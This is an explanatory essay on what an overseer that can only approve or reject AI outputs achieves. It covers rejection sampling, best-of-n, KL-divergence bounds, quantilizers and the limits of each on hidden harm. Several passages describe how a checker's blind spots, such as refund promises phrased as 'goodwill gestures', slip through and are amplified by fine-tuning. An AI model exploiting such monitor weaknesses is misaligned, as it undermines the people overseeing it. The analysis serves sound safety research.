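# What an overseer that can only veto outputs is able to achieve

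## What it means to oversee by veto alone

In oversight by veto, an AI system (the *proposer*) proposes outputs, and a person or a second program (the *overseer*) approves or rejects each one for release. A *veto* is a decision to reject an output. A veto-only overseer lacks the larger power of *rewriting*, which means changing an output or replacing it with another before release.

Suppose an online shoe shop has an AI assistant draft its replies to customers. A customer wants a refund on boots bought five months ago, but the shop accepts returns for only thirty days. A checker reads the assistant's draft and can approve or reject it, but can't edit it or write feedback. If the draft is perfect except for a wrong date, the checker has to either approve it with the error or reject the whole email. Suppose also that of every 100 drafts the assistant would write to this customer, 80 politely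 decline the refund and 20 promise it. The checker's job is to keep those 20 from being sent.

Developers build systems that let an overseer veto outputs or edit them. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a manual for a toolkit for building AI agents, lists four things a human can do when the software pauses an action for review: approve it, edit it, reject it, or answer in its place. For example, a human could edit an email's recipient before it is sent. A developer can switch editing off for any tool, and the sample code does so for the tool that runs database commands. In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, a check on a model's output can also either reject the text or alter it, for instance by removing sensitive data.

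One reason to give a checker only a veto, and not the larger power to edit, is that edits can go wrong. LangChain advises reviewers to edit conservatively, because a big change may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the same tool several times. A checker who can edit could also add a new mistake to the email, which a checker with only a veto cannot do.

### Why a draft is a draw

What a veto achieves depends on what the proposer would have produced otherwise, so it helps to know how a language model produces text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as a system that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. In the book's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33.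 The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picked "all", the next token is "the" with probability 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

The same applies to a whole email of a few hundred tokens. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a second run on the same request will usually give a different email. The *base distribution* is how likely the proposer is to produce each possible output when nobody intervenes. In the boots example, the draft is a refusal 80 per cent of the time and a promise the other 20 per cent.

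A base distribution belongs to one particular request. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical study of checkers that make mistakes, fixes a single query before defining anything else. If the customer's message or the shop's standing instructions change, so do the probabilities. Some software skips the random pick and always takes the most probable token. All the probability is then on one text, so asking again returns the draft the checker already rejected.

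### After a rejection

Rejecting a draft only stops that draft from going out. The system's designer still has to decide what happens next.

The simplest choice is to stop. The customer then gets the *fallback*, which is the refusal, silence or default action that follows when the overseer approves nothing. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, the manual of a library for checking model outputs, describes a setting that returns an empty value in place of a failed text. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a block that replaces the offending text with a preset message. Although this is a kind of replacement, someone wrote the message in advance and it is the same whatever the draft contained, so the overseer cannot use it to answer this customer. If the overseer could choose from fifty stock replies, vetoing would be less distinct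 from rewriting. With a single stock reply, the shop in the example sends a polite refusal 80 per cent of the time and "a colleague will contact you" the other 20 per cent.

Alternatively, the system can keep drawing until the checker approves an output. This is *rejection sampling*. Dorner and colleagues define its output distribution as the base distribution restricted to outputs that the checker accepts. If the checker never errs, every customer gets a polite refusal, and the relative proportions of the different polite refusals stay the same. The technique goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who described it in a 1947 letter, as Eckhardt recounts in *The Monte Carlo Method* (1987). *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (von Neumann, 1961) also gives a version that gets a fair result from a biased coin by tossing it twice, discarding the pair if both tosses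 match, and otherwise counting heads-tails as heads and tails-heads as tails.

Real systems limit the number of attempts, and what they do at the limit matters. In the method of *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026), a model writes its reasoning one step at a time, and the software discards any step that scores below a threshold and draws a replacement. If every permitted attempt fails, the software keeps the highest-scoring one. That is reasonable for finishing a maths problem, but in the shop it would let a refund promise reach a customer after enough bad drafts in a row.

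In the third procedure, *best-of-n*, the system draws n outputs, scores them all, and releases the one with the highest score. Unlike the other two procedures, plain best-of-n always releases something. If the shop draws two drafts and sends the better one, it still sends a promise when both drafts are promises, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent.

A standard yardstick for comparing these procedures is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each possible output, divide its new probability by its old one and take the natural logarithm. Then average the results, weighting each by its new probability:

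KL(new ‖ base) = Σ new(x) · ln[ new(x) / base(x) ]

With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the shop, redrawing until approval moves the split from 80/20 to 100/0. Promises now have probability zero and contribute nothing to the sum, which leaves 1 × ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. Best-of-two moves the split to 96/4:

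0.96 × ln(0.96/0.8) + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.2) = 0.175 − 0.064 = 0.11 nats

By this measure, the second procedure shifts the assistant's behaviour half as far as the first. The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the redrawing case makes the answer infinite, because the calculation then divides the old 20 per cent by zero.

Suppose a checker can rewrite drafts and replaces every one with a particular email that the assistant would produce once in a billion tries. The resulting divergence from the assistant's usual output is ln(1,000,000,000), or 20.7 nats, and the change takes a minute of typing. If the assistant would never produce the email, the divergence is infinite. A checker who can only veto could never get that email, however many drafts they rejected.

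### Whole texts, tokens and actions

So far the checker has judged complete emails. In a *token veto*, the overseer instead rejects single tokens while the text is still being generated. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) uses a procedure of this sort. The software compares the opening of each draft with a set of filters and abandons the draft as soon as one matches. It then sets the probability of the offending token at that point to zero and rescales the rest, so that later drafts do not repeat the error. This saves time because an email that goes wrong in its first line does not have to be finished. However, the overseer must judge a text by its beginning, and some ways of blocking tokens distort the probabilities of the texts that remain.

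With an *agent*, a system that takes actions through software tools, it is natural to veto individual actions. If the shop's assistant can also look up orders, issue refunds and send messages, the checker can let it draft anything and veto only the refund. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which a second program reviews each action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), after a block the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking a human to approve actions.

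When an overseer vetoes an agent's actions one at a time, rejecting the fourth does not undo the first three. The agent also continues from a record that includes the rejection, so its next proposal comes from a different distribution than the last one did. In computer security, the theory of monitors that watch a running program also distinguishes monitors that can only halt the program from those that can edit what it does.

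### Where a veto ends and rewriting begins

A usable test of whether an overseer only vetoes is whether the released output is, in full, one the proposer put forward. Most cases clearly pass or fail, but a few common practices are harder to classify.

A checker that can delete parts of a draft has more than a veto, because it can create a new message without adding any words. If it deletes "not" from the draft "We will not refund this purchase", it has made the shop promise a refund.

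Wisconsin's constitution allows the governor to approve a spending bill in part. In 2023 the legislature passed a two-year increase in the limit on school districts' revenue, and Governor Tony Evers extended it by 400 years by striking out words and digits, as McCarthy recounts in *Developments in the Governor’s Partial Veto Authority* (2025). The deletions changed 2025 into 2425, according to the State Democracy Research Initiative's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2024–25 Term Review and 2025–26 Preview*. (Removing the "20" and the dash from "2024-25" leaves "2425".) Two taxpayers sued, arguing that 402 years is not a part of two years, and lost. The constitution already barred governors from striking letters to make new words, but the court found that it did not bar them from striking digits to make new numbers. Voters have since approved an amendment limiting the partial veto, as Goldstein reports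 in *Two Republican constitutional amendments pass, one fails. Here’s what that means.* (2026).

Deleting part of an output and releasing the rest therefore counts as rewriting, not vetoing. Software makers tend to classify it the same way. Guardrails AI, for example, lists removing dubious sentences as a "fix", separately from withholding the text.

But the test depends on what counts as one output. In an example from LangChain's manual, a user tells an agent to archive old orders and then delete them. The agent proposes both actions at once, and the reviewer must decide on each separately. If the reviewer rejects the archiving and approves the deletion, the orders are destroyed without a copy, which the agent never proposed. An overseer who rules on actions separately can therefore change a plan using only vetoes and approvals, as the governor changed the bill. If the parts only make sense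 together, it is safer to make the overseer approve or reject them together.

Rejecting with a comment is harder to classify. LangChain's reject option can include a message, and the manual's example uses it to tell the agent to write to a different folder. The programming tool Cursor has an automated checker that sends the agent an explanation whenever it blocks an action. The proposer still writes whatever goes out next, so by the test this is a veto. But the comment becomes part of the text from which the model continues, so the next draft comes from a new base distribution. "Too curt" shifts that distribution a little. "Send exactly the following" followed by a complete email amounts to rewriting, if the assistant complies. It seems best to treat the comment as a separate power, an instruction sent along with a veto. A bare veto carries no instruction, and in strict rejection sampling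 the proposer does not even learn that it was vetoed, because the replacement is generated from the same request as before.

Ranking differs from vetoing single drafts because the overseer compares drafts with one another. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, from verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate against a standard. A ranker can favour a warm refusal over a cold one when both are acceptable. A checker who sees one draft at a time can do that only by rejecting the cold one and hoping for a better one. Ranking still counts as oversight by veto, because the proposer wrote every word of any text the ranker releases. However, a pure ranker cannot reject the whole batch.

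### Training on what the overseer approved

Suppose the shop saves every approved email and at the end of the month *fine-tunes* the assistant on them, which means training it further to imitate them. The assistant might then decline in 95 of 100 drafts before a checker sees them. A veto only determines what happens to an output and doesn't change the assistant, so with vetoes alone the old 80/20 split would return whenever the checker was absent. Fine-tuning changes the base distribution, and the change persists without the checker. It can also spread to kinds of email that no checker has reviewed.

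The approvals can provide a lot of training signal. Dorner and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning a model to match its own rejection-sampled outputs did about as well as reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a numerical reward. They help explain this by proving that, in reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence from the base distribution, the best policy converges to the rejection-sampling distribution as the penalty's weight approaches zero. Anyone who has many yes-or-no decisions and can retrain the model can, in effect, build the checker into the assistant.

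That includes the checker's blind spots. Stroebl and colleagues warn that imperfect checks let bad examples into such training data, and that models trained on their feedback may learn to exploit the checks' weaknesses. Suppose 20 of every 100 drafts promise a refund, and 5 of those call it a "goodwill gesture", which the checker always misses. If the checker blocks the other 15, the 5 it missed make up nearly 6 per cent of the 85 approved emails. An assistant that learned to match the approved emails exactly would write such promises at that rate on its own, up from 5 per cent before checking began.

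## How far a veto can shift what the system puts out

Although the shop's checker can only approve or reject drafts, what customers receive may differ greatly from what the assistant would have sent on its own. How much it differs depends on what the system does after a rejection and on the *acceptance rate* a, the share of the proposer's drafts that the overseer approves. In the boots example, a is 0.8.

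### Stopping

If the system stops at the first rejection, a draft goes out only when the assistant writes it and the checker approves it. An approved email therefore keeps exactly the probability it had before, and a rejected one drops to zero. If a is the probability that the checker approves a draft, the remaining 1 − a goes to the fallback, which is the only output that becomes more likely.

Stopping at a rejection and sending a stock message can look like a drastic change when measured by KL divergence. Suppose the assistant would itself write the stock message, "a colleague will contact you", once in a million drafts. The checker's rejections raise that to 20 per cent, which adds 0.2 × ln(200,000), or about 2.4 nats. Redrawing until approval gives a divergence of only 0.22 nats. If the assistant would never write the stock message, stopping gives an infinite divergence. These large values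 shouldn't worry the shop, because someone there wrote the message and knows what it says. KL divergence measures how unusual the outputs have become for the proposer, which is a poor guide to danger when a person chose the unusual output in advance.

### Drawing again until the checker approves

Now suppose the system redraws after every rejection. Take one particular approved email, x. It goes out on the first draft with probability base(x). For it to go out on the second, the checker must reject the first draft, which happens with probability 1 − a, and the assistant must then write x. For the third draft there must be two rejections, and so on. Adding these up gives a geometric series:

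new(x) = base(x) · [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …] = base(x) / a

Every approved output becomes exactly 1/a times as likely as before, where a is the probability that the overseer approves a randomly drawn output, and every rejected output has probability zero. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives the same distribution for rewind-and-repeat, a procedure that redraws until a score reaches a threshold.

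Because the factor is the same for all approved outputs, the ratios among them stay fixed. Suppose the assistant produces 80 refusals per 100 drafts, 60 curt and 20 warm. After redrawing, 75 are curt and 25 are warm. The ratio is still three to one, so a checker who approves both kinds cannot change it.

The KL divergence is ln(1/a), because it is the average of the logarithm of new(x)/base(x), and that ratio is 1/a for every output the overseer allows.

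| Acceptance rate | Each approved output becomes | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 times likelier | 0.22 nats |
| 0.5 | 2 times likelier | 0.69 nats |
| 0.05 | 20 times likelier | 3.00 nats |
| 0.01 | 100 times likelier | 4.61 nats |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times likelier | 6.91 nats |

The divergence grows slowly as the acceptance rate falls, by 0.69 nats with each halving. Even a checker who rejects 999 drafts in 1,000 shifts the assistant's output only a third as far as the person who typed the one-in-a-billion email did.

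These numbers apply to one request at a time, and an average over requests can hide a large shift in one of them. Suppose the checker approves every draft for 99 customers but only one draft in 1,000 for the hundredth. The average acceptance rate across customers is about 99 per cent, yet each email approved for the hundredth customer is 1,000 times as likely as it would have been without the checker.

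An operator can estimate the shift from a log of attempts, without knowing a. If the checker approves the Mth draft, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(M − 1), or zero if the first draft passed. Beirami and colleagues prove that the average of this estimate, over many runs of the same request, is exactly ln(1/a).

### The smallest shift that removes the rejected outputs

Redrawing is also the gentlest way to get rid of what the overseer rejects, if KL divergence is the measure of gentleness. Let q be any distribution that never releases a rejected output, however the system produces it. For each output that q can release, the ratio q(x)/base(x) splits into two factors: how q compares with the redrawing distribution, and how the redrawing distribution compares with the base. The latter is always 1/a. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

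KL(q ‖ base) = KL(q ‖ redrawing) + ln(1/a)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So any method that removes the rejected outputs shifts the assistant by at least ln(1/a), and only redrawing shifts it by exactly that amount.

This applies to rewriters too. Suppose an editor replaces each of the 20 refund promises with one of the assistant's warm refusals, keeping the usual mix of warm wordings. Customers now get 60 curt emails and 40 warm ones. Only the warm emails contribute to the divergence, which is 0.4 × ln 2, or 0.28 nats, compared with 0.22 for redrawing. The shop may well prefer the editor's version, but it departs slightly more from what the assistant does by itself.

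### Approving by lottery

The ratios are fixed because the checker always treats the same email the same way. A checker that can decide at random whether to veto an email can change the ratios.

Suppose the shop wants half its replies warm and half curt, with no promises. The base distribution is 20 per cent warm, 60 per cent curt and 20 per cent promises. The checker approves every warm email, rejects every promise, and approves each curt email with probability one third. Of every 100 drafts, 20 warm and 20 curt ones pass on average, so the shop gets its even split. The acceptance rate is 0.4, compared with 0.8 if the checker rejected only promises.

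The same trick works for any target distribution q, provided there is some number M such that q makes no output more than M times likelier than the base does. The overseer approves output x with probability

q(x) / [M · base(x)]

which the condition keeps at or below 1. The approved drafts then follow q exactly, and the acceptance rate is 1/M. (In the shop, warm emails go from 20 to 50 per cent, so M is 2.5 and the acceptance rate is 0.4.) It also works in reverse. If an overseer approves a share a of the drafts, by whatever rule and with whatever coin tosses, no output can come out more than 1/a times likelier. So a veto with redrawing at acceptance rate 1/M or more can reach every distribution whose ratio to the base is at most M, and can reach no others.

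This is fairly generous for short answers, but for long ones M can become enormous even when the change seems mild. Suppose the shop wants a style in which each token of a typical email is 5 per cent likelier than under the assistant's usual style. Over 300 tokens, the ratio is 1.05 to the power of 300, or about 2.3 million. Sriraman and Block (2026) make a similar point against earlier theory in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They think that when rewards are not simply yes or no, a uniform limit on the ratio is unlikely to hold for a reasonable target, because language models now write such long outputs. They therefore use a looser measure based on how much of the target's probability lies on outputs whose ratio exceeds M.

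An overseer that can rewrite outputs has no such limit on how much likelier it can make one of them, even if it rarely intervenes. A checker who approves 99 drafts in 100 can make any given email at most about 1.01 times likelier. An editor who leaves 99 drafts in 100 alone and replaces the other with a favourite email, which the assistant would write once in a billion tries, makes that email ten million times likelier. Yet the editor's KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, because KL is an average and the email still goes out only one time in 100. A small KL divergence therefore does not rule out a huge increase in one rare output, while a limit on the ratio does, and this difference matters a lot for safety.

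### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n always releases its top-scoring draft, so it has no acceptance rate. To find the resulting probabilities, suppose every possible output has a different score. The winner scores no higher than x only if all n drafts score no higher than x. Write F(x) for the probability that a single draft scores no higher than x, and G(x) for the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then, as Beirami and colleagues show,

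new(x) = F(x)ⁿ − G(x)ⁿ

If the overseer in the shop ranks warm refusals first, curt refusals second and promises last, and sends the higher-ranked of two drafts, promises fall to 4 per cent as before, curt refusals stay at 60 per cent and warm refusals rise from 20 to 36 per cent. Unlike a plain veto, the ranking changes the mix of acceptable emails.

The ratio is limited here too. An email can go out only if it is among the n drafts, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. So no output becomes more than n times likelier, and the KL divergence is at most ln n. This argument doesn't depend on the scores, so it holds even if the chooser is careless, biased or malicious, as long as the chooser must release one of the n drafts.

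*ExpBoN* (2026) uses that freedom to choose less greedily. It adds random noise to each score before picking the highest, which puts a second cap on the divergence, equal to the square of the range of scores divided by twice the square of the noise's scale. If the noise's scale equals the range of scores, the divergence stays below 0.5 nats even with a million drafts. But every output, including the bad ones, then keeps at least 37 per cent of its old probability, so at least 7 per cent of the shop's emails would still promise a refund.

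#### The formula that was only an upper bound

For ordinary best-of-n, many papers state the KL divergence as an exact formula:

ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence and that the true value can be much smaller. Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-n releases the bad output only if all n drafts are bad, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of the good output approaches 1 and the divergence approaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula's value keeps rising, to 2.05 nats at n = 20 and 5.91 at n = 1,000.

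The formula comes from giving each draft a rank between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means that it beats 90 per cent of drafts. A single draft's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The rank of the best of n drafts has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at u, and the KL divergence of that distribution from the uniform one is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence for the emails the shop sends can be smaller, because an email with a sizeable probability covers a range of ranks, and grouping those ranks together discards information. Discarding information can never increase a KL divergence, so the formula gives an upper bound.

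If no single output is at all likely, little gets lumped together and the formula is accurate. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. If the assistant's most likely email has a probability of one in a million, the error at n = 20 is under 0.001 nats. The error can be substantial for questions with short, predictable answers. When they tested the Gemma 9B model with the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at about 20 drafts.

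Ties between drafts also reduce the divergence, and an overseer who only says yes or no creates many ties. Suppose that overseer looks at 20 drafts and the system releases an approved one at random, or a random rejected one if none passes. Each possible email may be extremely rare, but the overseer gives only two scores, so the case resembles the two-output example. If 5 per cent of drafts are acceptable, the system sends an approved email 64 per cent of the time and the divergence is 1.29 nats, well under the 2.05 that the formula gives.

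#### Twenty drafts spent two ways

An overseer who approves 5 per cent of drafts, and has the system redraw until one is approved, reviews 20 drafts on average, the same number that best-of-20 always uses. Redrawing shifts the output by 3.00 nats, while best-of-20 shifts it by at most 2.05.

Another way to compare them is the *win rate*, the chance that a released output scores higher than a fresh draft from the unaided proposer, counting a tie as half a win. For best-of-n it is at most n/(n + 1). The n drafts given to the selector and the fresh draft are all equally likely to be the best if no scores tie, so the fresh draft is the best once in n + 1 times. For n = 20 the limit is 95.2 per cent. Ties lower the limit. In the two-output example the win rate is at most 75 per cent, because even a system that always gives the good output ties with half of the fresh drafts.

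If the overseer approves exactly the top-scoring share a, redrawing has a win rate of 1 − a/2. At a 5 per cent acceptance rate, the win rate is 97.5 per cent, which is higher than best-of-20 achieves with the same average number of drafts. Dorner and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the checker's errors, redrawing is also at least as accurate as best-of-n when both use the same average number of drafts. With a perfect checker and 5 per cent of drafts correct, redrawing always ends in a correct answer, while best-of-20 does so 64 per cent of the time.

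At equal divergence, however, best-of-20 has a higher win rate than redrawing. To hold redrawing to 2.05 nats, the divergence of best-of-20, the overseer would have to approve about 13 per cent of drafts, and the win rate would fall to 93.5 per cent. Beirami and colleagues likewise find in their worked examples that best-of-n comes very close to the highest win rate any method can reach for a given divergence.

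This is consistent with the proof that redrawing makes the smallest possible shift, because the two results concern different goals. Redrawing makes the smallest shift, in nats, that guarantees a rejected output never goes out. If the goal is a high average rank, and an occasional poor output is tolerable, a hard cutoff shifts the outputs more than necessary. A checker whose job is to stop refund promises does need the hard cutoff.

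### A limit on harm that nobody notices

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the limit on the ratio into a safety proposal. Taylor was concerned about AI systems whose goals leave out something people care about. *New paper*, MIRI's summary of the proposal, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. If the system searches for the highest-scoring action, it may find an unforeseen strategy that causes one. Taylor's alternative, a *quantilizer*, ranks the actions in some base distribution by score, keeps a top share such as the best 10 per cent, and picks from that share at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

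An overseer who approves the top-scoring share a, with redrawing, does the same thing. So the guarantee carries over. Let harm(x) be some damage that the overseer can't see, which is zero for most outputs and never negative. Because no output becomes more than 1/a times likelier,

average harm after the veto ≤ (average harm before the veto) / a

If one in 100,000 of the proposer's unfiltered outputs does hidden damage, and the overseer approves 1 per cent of outputs, then at most one in 1,000 released outputs does that damage. The rate reaches that limit only if the overseer approves every harmful output. If the hidden damage is unrelated to what the overseer looks for, the rate stays at one in 100,000.

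Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to a big heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who takes an apple at random will very likely get a good one, even if they can't tell which one is rotten. But someone who searches for the apple that scores highest on an imperfect test might pick the rotten one.

A stricter overseer has a lower acceptance rate, a, so a veto with redrawing can amplify whatever the overseer misses by a larger factor, 1/a. A designer can limit this amplification by capping the number of drafts. With a 1 per cent acceptance rate and a cap of ten drafts, no output becomes more than 9.6 times likelier, although nine customers in ten get the fallback. Stopping after the first rejection gives a multiplier of 1, so hidden harm does not grow, provided the fallback is harmless. A cap reduces the number of approved emails sent but not the share of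 them that are harmful.

#### Why nothing looser has the same guarantee

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives Taylor's proofs in a more general form. If some other scheme makes one output more than 1/a times as likely as the proposer does, all the hidden harm might come from that output, and the scheme would then exceed the limit. If the scheme releases something the proposer would never produce, the harm might come from that instead. The proposer's record gives no information about such an output, and the possible loss has no limit.

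An overseer who rewrites outputs can read an email before sending it, which may be enough for a refund reply. But the assurance then depends on the overseer's judgement, whereas the limit on how far a veto can shift the outputs holds even if the overseer understands nothing about the harm.

Among all schemes that keep every ratio at or below 1/a, the quantilizer also gets the highest average score. To maximize the average under that limit, a scheme raises the probability of the top-scoring output by the full factor of 1/a, then does the same for the next one, and continues until no probability is left. The result is the base distribution restricted to its top fraction a by score, which is the quantilizer. So a designer who accepts the limit on hidden harm loses no performance by using a simple score cutoff.

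Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. In the first, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the designer wanted it to move forward and stay up. In the second, a pinball player could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table forever. In the third, the score rewarded a car for moving to the right, when the aim was to finish quickly. The quantilizers learned to imitate the top-scoring share of human demonstrations. On all three tasks, systems trained to maximise the flawed score exploited it, and the quantilizers did better than them by the designer's real standard.

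The results were weaker when the quantilizers were compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations. On the hopping task, imitating the top 1 per cent did substantially better than plain imitation, but imitating larger shares helped little. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse. This is surprising for pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points to two gaps between theory and practice. The quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations instead of the true base distribution, and they learned to imitate the selected share only approximately. Rejection sampling from a language model avoids both gaps because it draws drafts straight from the base distribution and filters them directly. The experiments are therefore better evidence about training on selected examples than about vetoing outputs at release.

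### Who vouches for the base distribution?

The guarantee limits harm only to a multiple of the proposer's own rate of harm, so it is weak when that rate is high. If one unfiltered output in 50 does hidden damage and the overseer approves 1 per cent, the formula allows up to two harmful outputs for every output released, which is no limit. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. They also warn that shrinking the top share seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

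MIRI suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. There is some reason to trust this distribution, because people have a long record of doing ordinary things without disaster. In oversight by veto, however, the base distribution usually comes from the AI system itself, whose reliability may be in doubt.

Sampling can justify some trust in the base distribution, the range of drafts the system produces before any veto. To show that fewer than one draft in 100,000 does a certain kind of damage, an organisation can generate 300,000 drafts and examine them. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a sample that size would contain at least one case 95 per cent of the time, so finding none is good evidence that the rate is lower. This is expensive and covers only the kinds of request sampled. It can catch harm that a hurried checker would overlook, but only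 if someone can recognise that harm on close inspection. For harm that no examiner would spot, trust in the base distribution needs some other basis.

The limit is somewhat useful even without such trust, because it compares the assistant with a veto to the same assistant without one. Adding a veto can make any of the proposer's faults at most 1/a times as frequent. Someone who was already willing to run the assistant without a checker therefore knows how much worse the checker could make things.

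#### Unseen benefits and repeated decisions

The argument leaves out unseen benefits. Suppose one draft in 50 adds a useful warning that the boots are slippery on ice, and the checker always rejects it as off-topic. The veto then removes a benefit that nobody was tracking. If a base distribution does well on balance because hidden benefits offset hidden harms, selection might remove the benefits and keep the harms. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, any departure from the base distribution might turn out arbitrarily badly, so only leaving it unchanged keeps a guarantee. An overseer can still apply the 1/a limit to the harms alone, but this requires knowing how much harm the proposer does, without subtracting any good it does.

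MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If each email does separate damage, the limit applies to each and the total grows by a factor of at most 1/a. But if the damage needs two unlikely steps in a row, each step might become 100 times more likely and the combination 10,000 times more likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by assuming a form of independence about the costs, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the resulting behaviour. That assumption is doubtful for an agent whose steps are parts of one plan.

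### Counting selection in bits

Another objection is that quantilizers are just optimisers in disguise. It starts from information theory, which measures a choice in *bits*: picking one of two equally likely options takes one bit, one of four takes two, and one of 1/a takes log₂(1/a). By this count an overseer who approves 5 per cent of drafts applies 4.3 bits of selection, and one who approves 1 per cent applies 6.6. (A bit is 0.69 nats, so this is the KL divergence of redrawing in another unit.)

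If the proposer's drafts were numbered in advance and the overseer accepted 1 per cent of them, the first accepted draft would probably be among the first few hundred, and its number would take only seven or eight bits to state. A perfect optimiser that could send only a number of that length would therefore do about as well as the overseer. The converse also holds. If strategies are computer programs and the base distribution generates programs at random, any program n bits long turns up about once in 2ⁿ tries, so a selector that keeps the best one in 2ⁿ will find something at least as good. A quantilizer would then be equivalent, to within a few bits, to an excellent optimiser with a very narrow output channel. People who worry about powerful AI have long considered narrow channels and have mostly not found them reassuring.

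The first half of this argument seems right, and it gives a fair measure of how little a veto can change the output. Getting the one-in-a-billion email from the assistant takes about 30 bits of selection, and an overseer who approves only one draft in 1,000 supplies about 10. An editor can supply all 30 by writing the email directly.

How far a veto can shift the output depends on the base distribution, meaning what the proposer already tends to produce. Among random programs, an instruction such as "run that powerful optimiser over there" is common because it is short. Among replies to customers about boots, the same instruction could be rarer than one in a trillion, and seven bits of selection would not be enough to find it. If the proposer writes a dangerous plan once in 100 drafts, though, 6.6 bits is enough. According to MIRI's summary, a quantilizer similarly won't hand its decisions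 to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution.

### The link to reinforcement learning

The standard way of training language models on human preferences is reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence, and it has a close mathematical connection to the veto. Training aims to maximise

average reward − β · KL(new ‖ base)

where β sets the price of moving away from the base distribution. The best possible solution, as Beirami and colleagues recall, multiplies each output's base probability by e raised to the power of its reward divided by β, then rescales everything to add up to 1.

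If each approved output earns a reward of 1 and each rejected one earns 0, all approved outputs get the same multiplier, so the ratios among them stay fixed, just as with redrawing. Suppose the overseer would approve 5 per cent of the base model's drafts. It would then approve 12.5 per cent of the trained model's outputs at β = 1, 89 per cent at β = 0.2 and 99.9 per cent at β = 0.1. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the model approaches the redrawing distribution, as Dorner and colleagues prove, and the multiplier on approved outputs rises towards 20 but never exceeds it. A model trained to this optimum on yes-or-no rewards is therefore subject to the same 1/a limit as the veto, and to the same limit on hidden harm.

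*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that best-of-n and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty give identical distributions for certain continuous rewards. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of an output's rank, the training solution multiplies the base probability by the rank raised to the power 1/β, which is exactly best-of-n when 1/β = n − 1. For other rewards the two methods differ, sometimes only slightly. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n reached a higher win rate than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the same divergence.

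The connection between selection and training weakens when rewards have no fixed scale, because selection uses only the order of the scores, while training also responds to the size of the gaps between them. Suppose the assistant writes a strange email once in a million drafts, and a faulty scorer gives it 100 while everything else gets between 0 and 1. An overseer who approves only the top 1 per cent makes that email at most 100 times more likely, or one in 10,000. Best-of-20 makes it at most 20 times more likely. A model trained to the optimum with a KL penalty of β = 1 would write it almost every time, because moving all the probability to that email adds a penalty of 13.8 nats but raises the reward by about 99 points. Carey similarly criticises methods that add a reward for imitation to a reward for performance, because they may settle on a single action, and then nothing limits the hidden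 loss.

Clipping the scores restores a limit. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, training to the optimum can raise any output's probability by at most a factor of e^(1/β), or about 2.7 when β = 1.

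## How many rejections it takes, and which behaviours stay out of reach

When a shop redraws until its checker approves a draft, every rejection uses computing time and the checker's time. If the checker approves a share a of the assistant's drafts, each released email takes 1/a drafts on average. To derive this, let N be the average. The assistant always writes a first draft. With probability 1 − a the checker rejects it, and the assistant then needs N more drafts on average. So N = 1 + (1 − a)N, which gives N = 1/a. In the boots example, a is 0.8, so each released email takes 1.25 drafts on average.

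Redrawing therefore makes an approved output likelier by a factor equal to the average number of drafts needed. Some requests need more drafts than average, because the chance that n drafts all fail is (1 − a)ⁿ, where a is the chance that a single draft is approved. When a is small, reaching a 95 per cent chance of an approval takes about three times the average number of drafts.

| Acceptance rate | Average drafts | Drafts for a 95% chance of approval | Average reading time at a minute per draft |
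|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 2 | 75 seconds |
| 0.05 | 20 | 59 | 20 minutes |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 17 hours |
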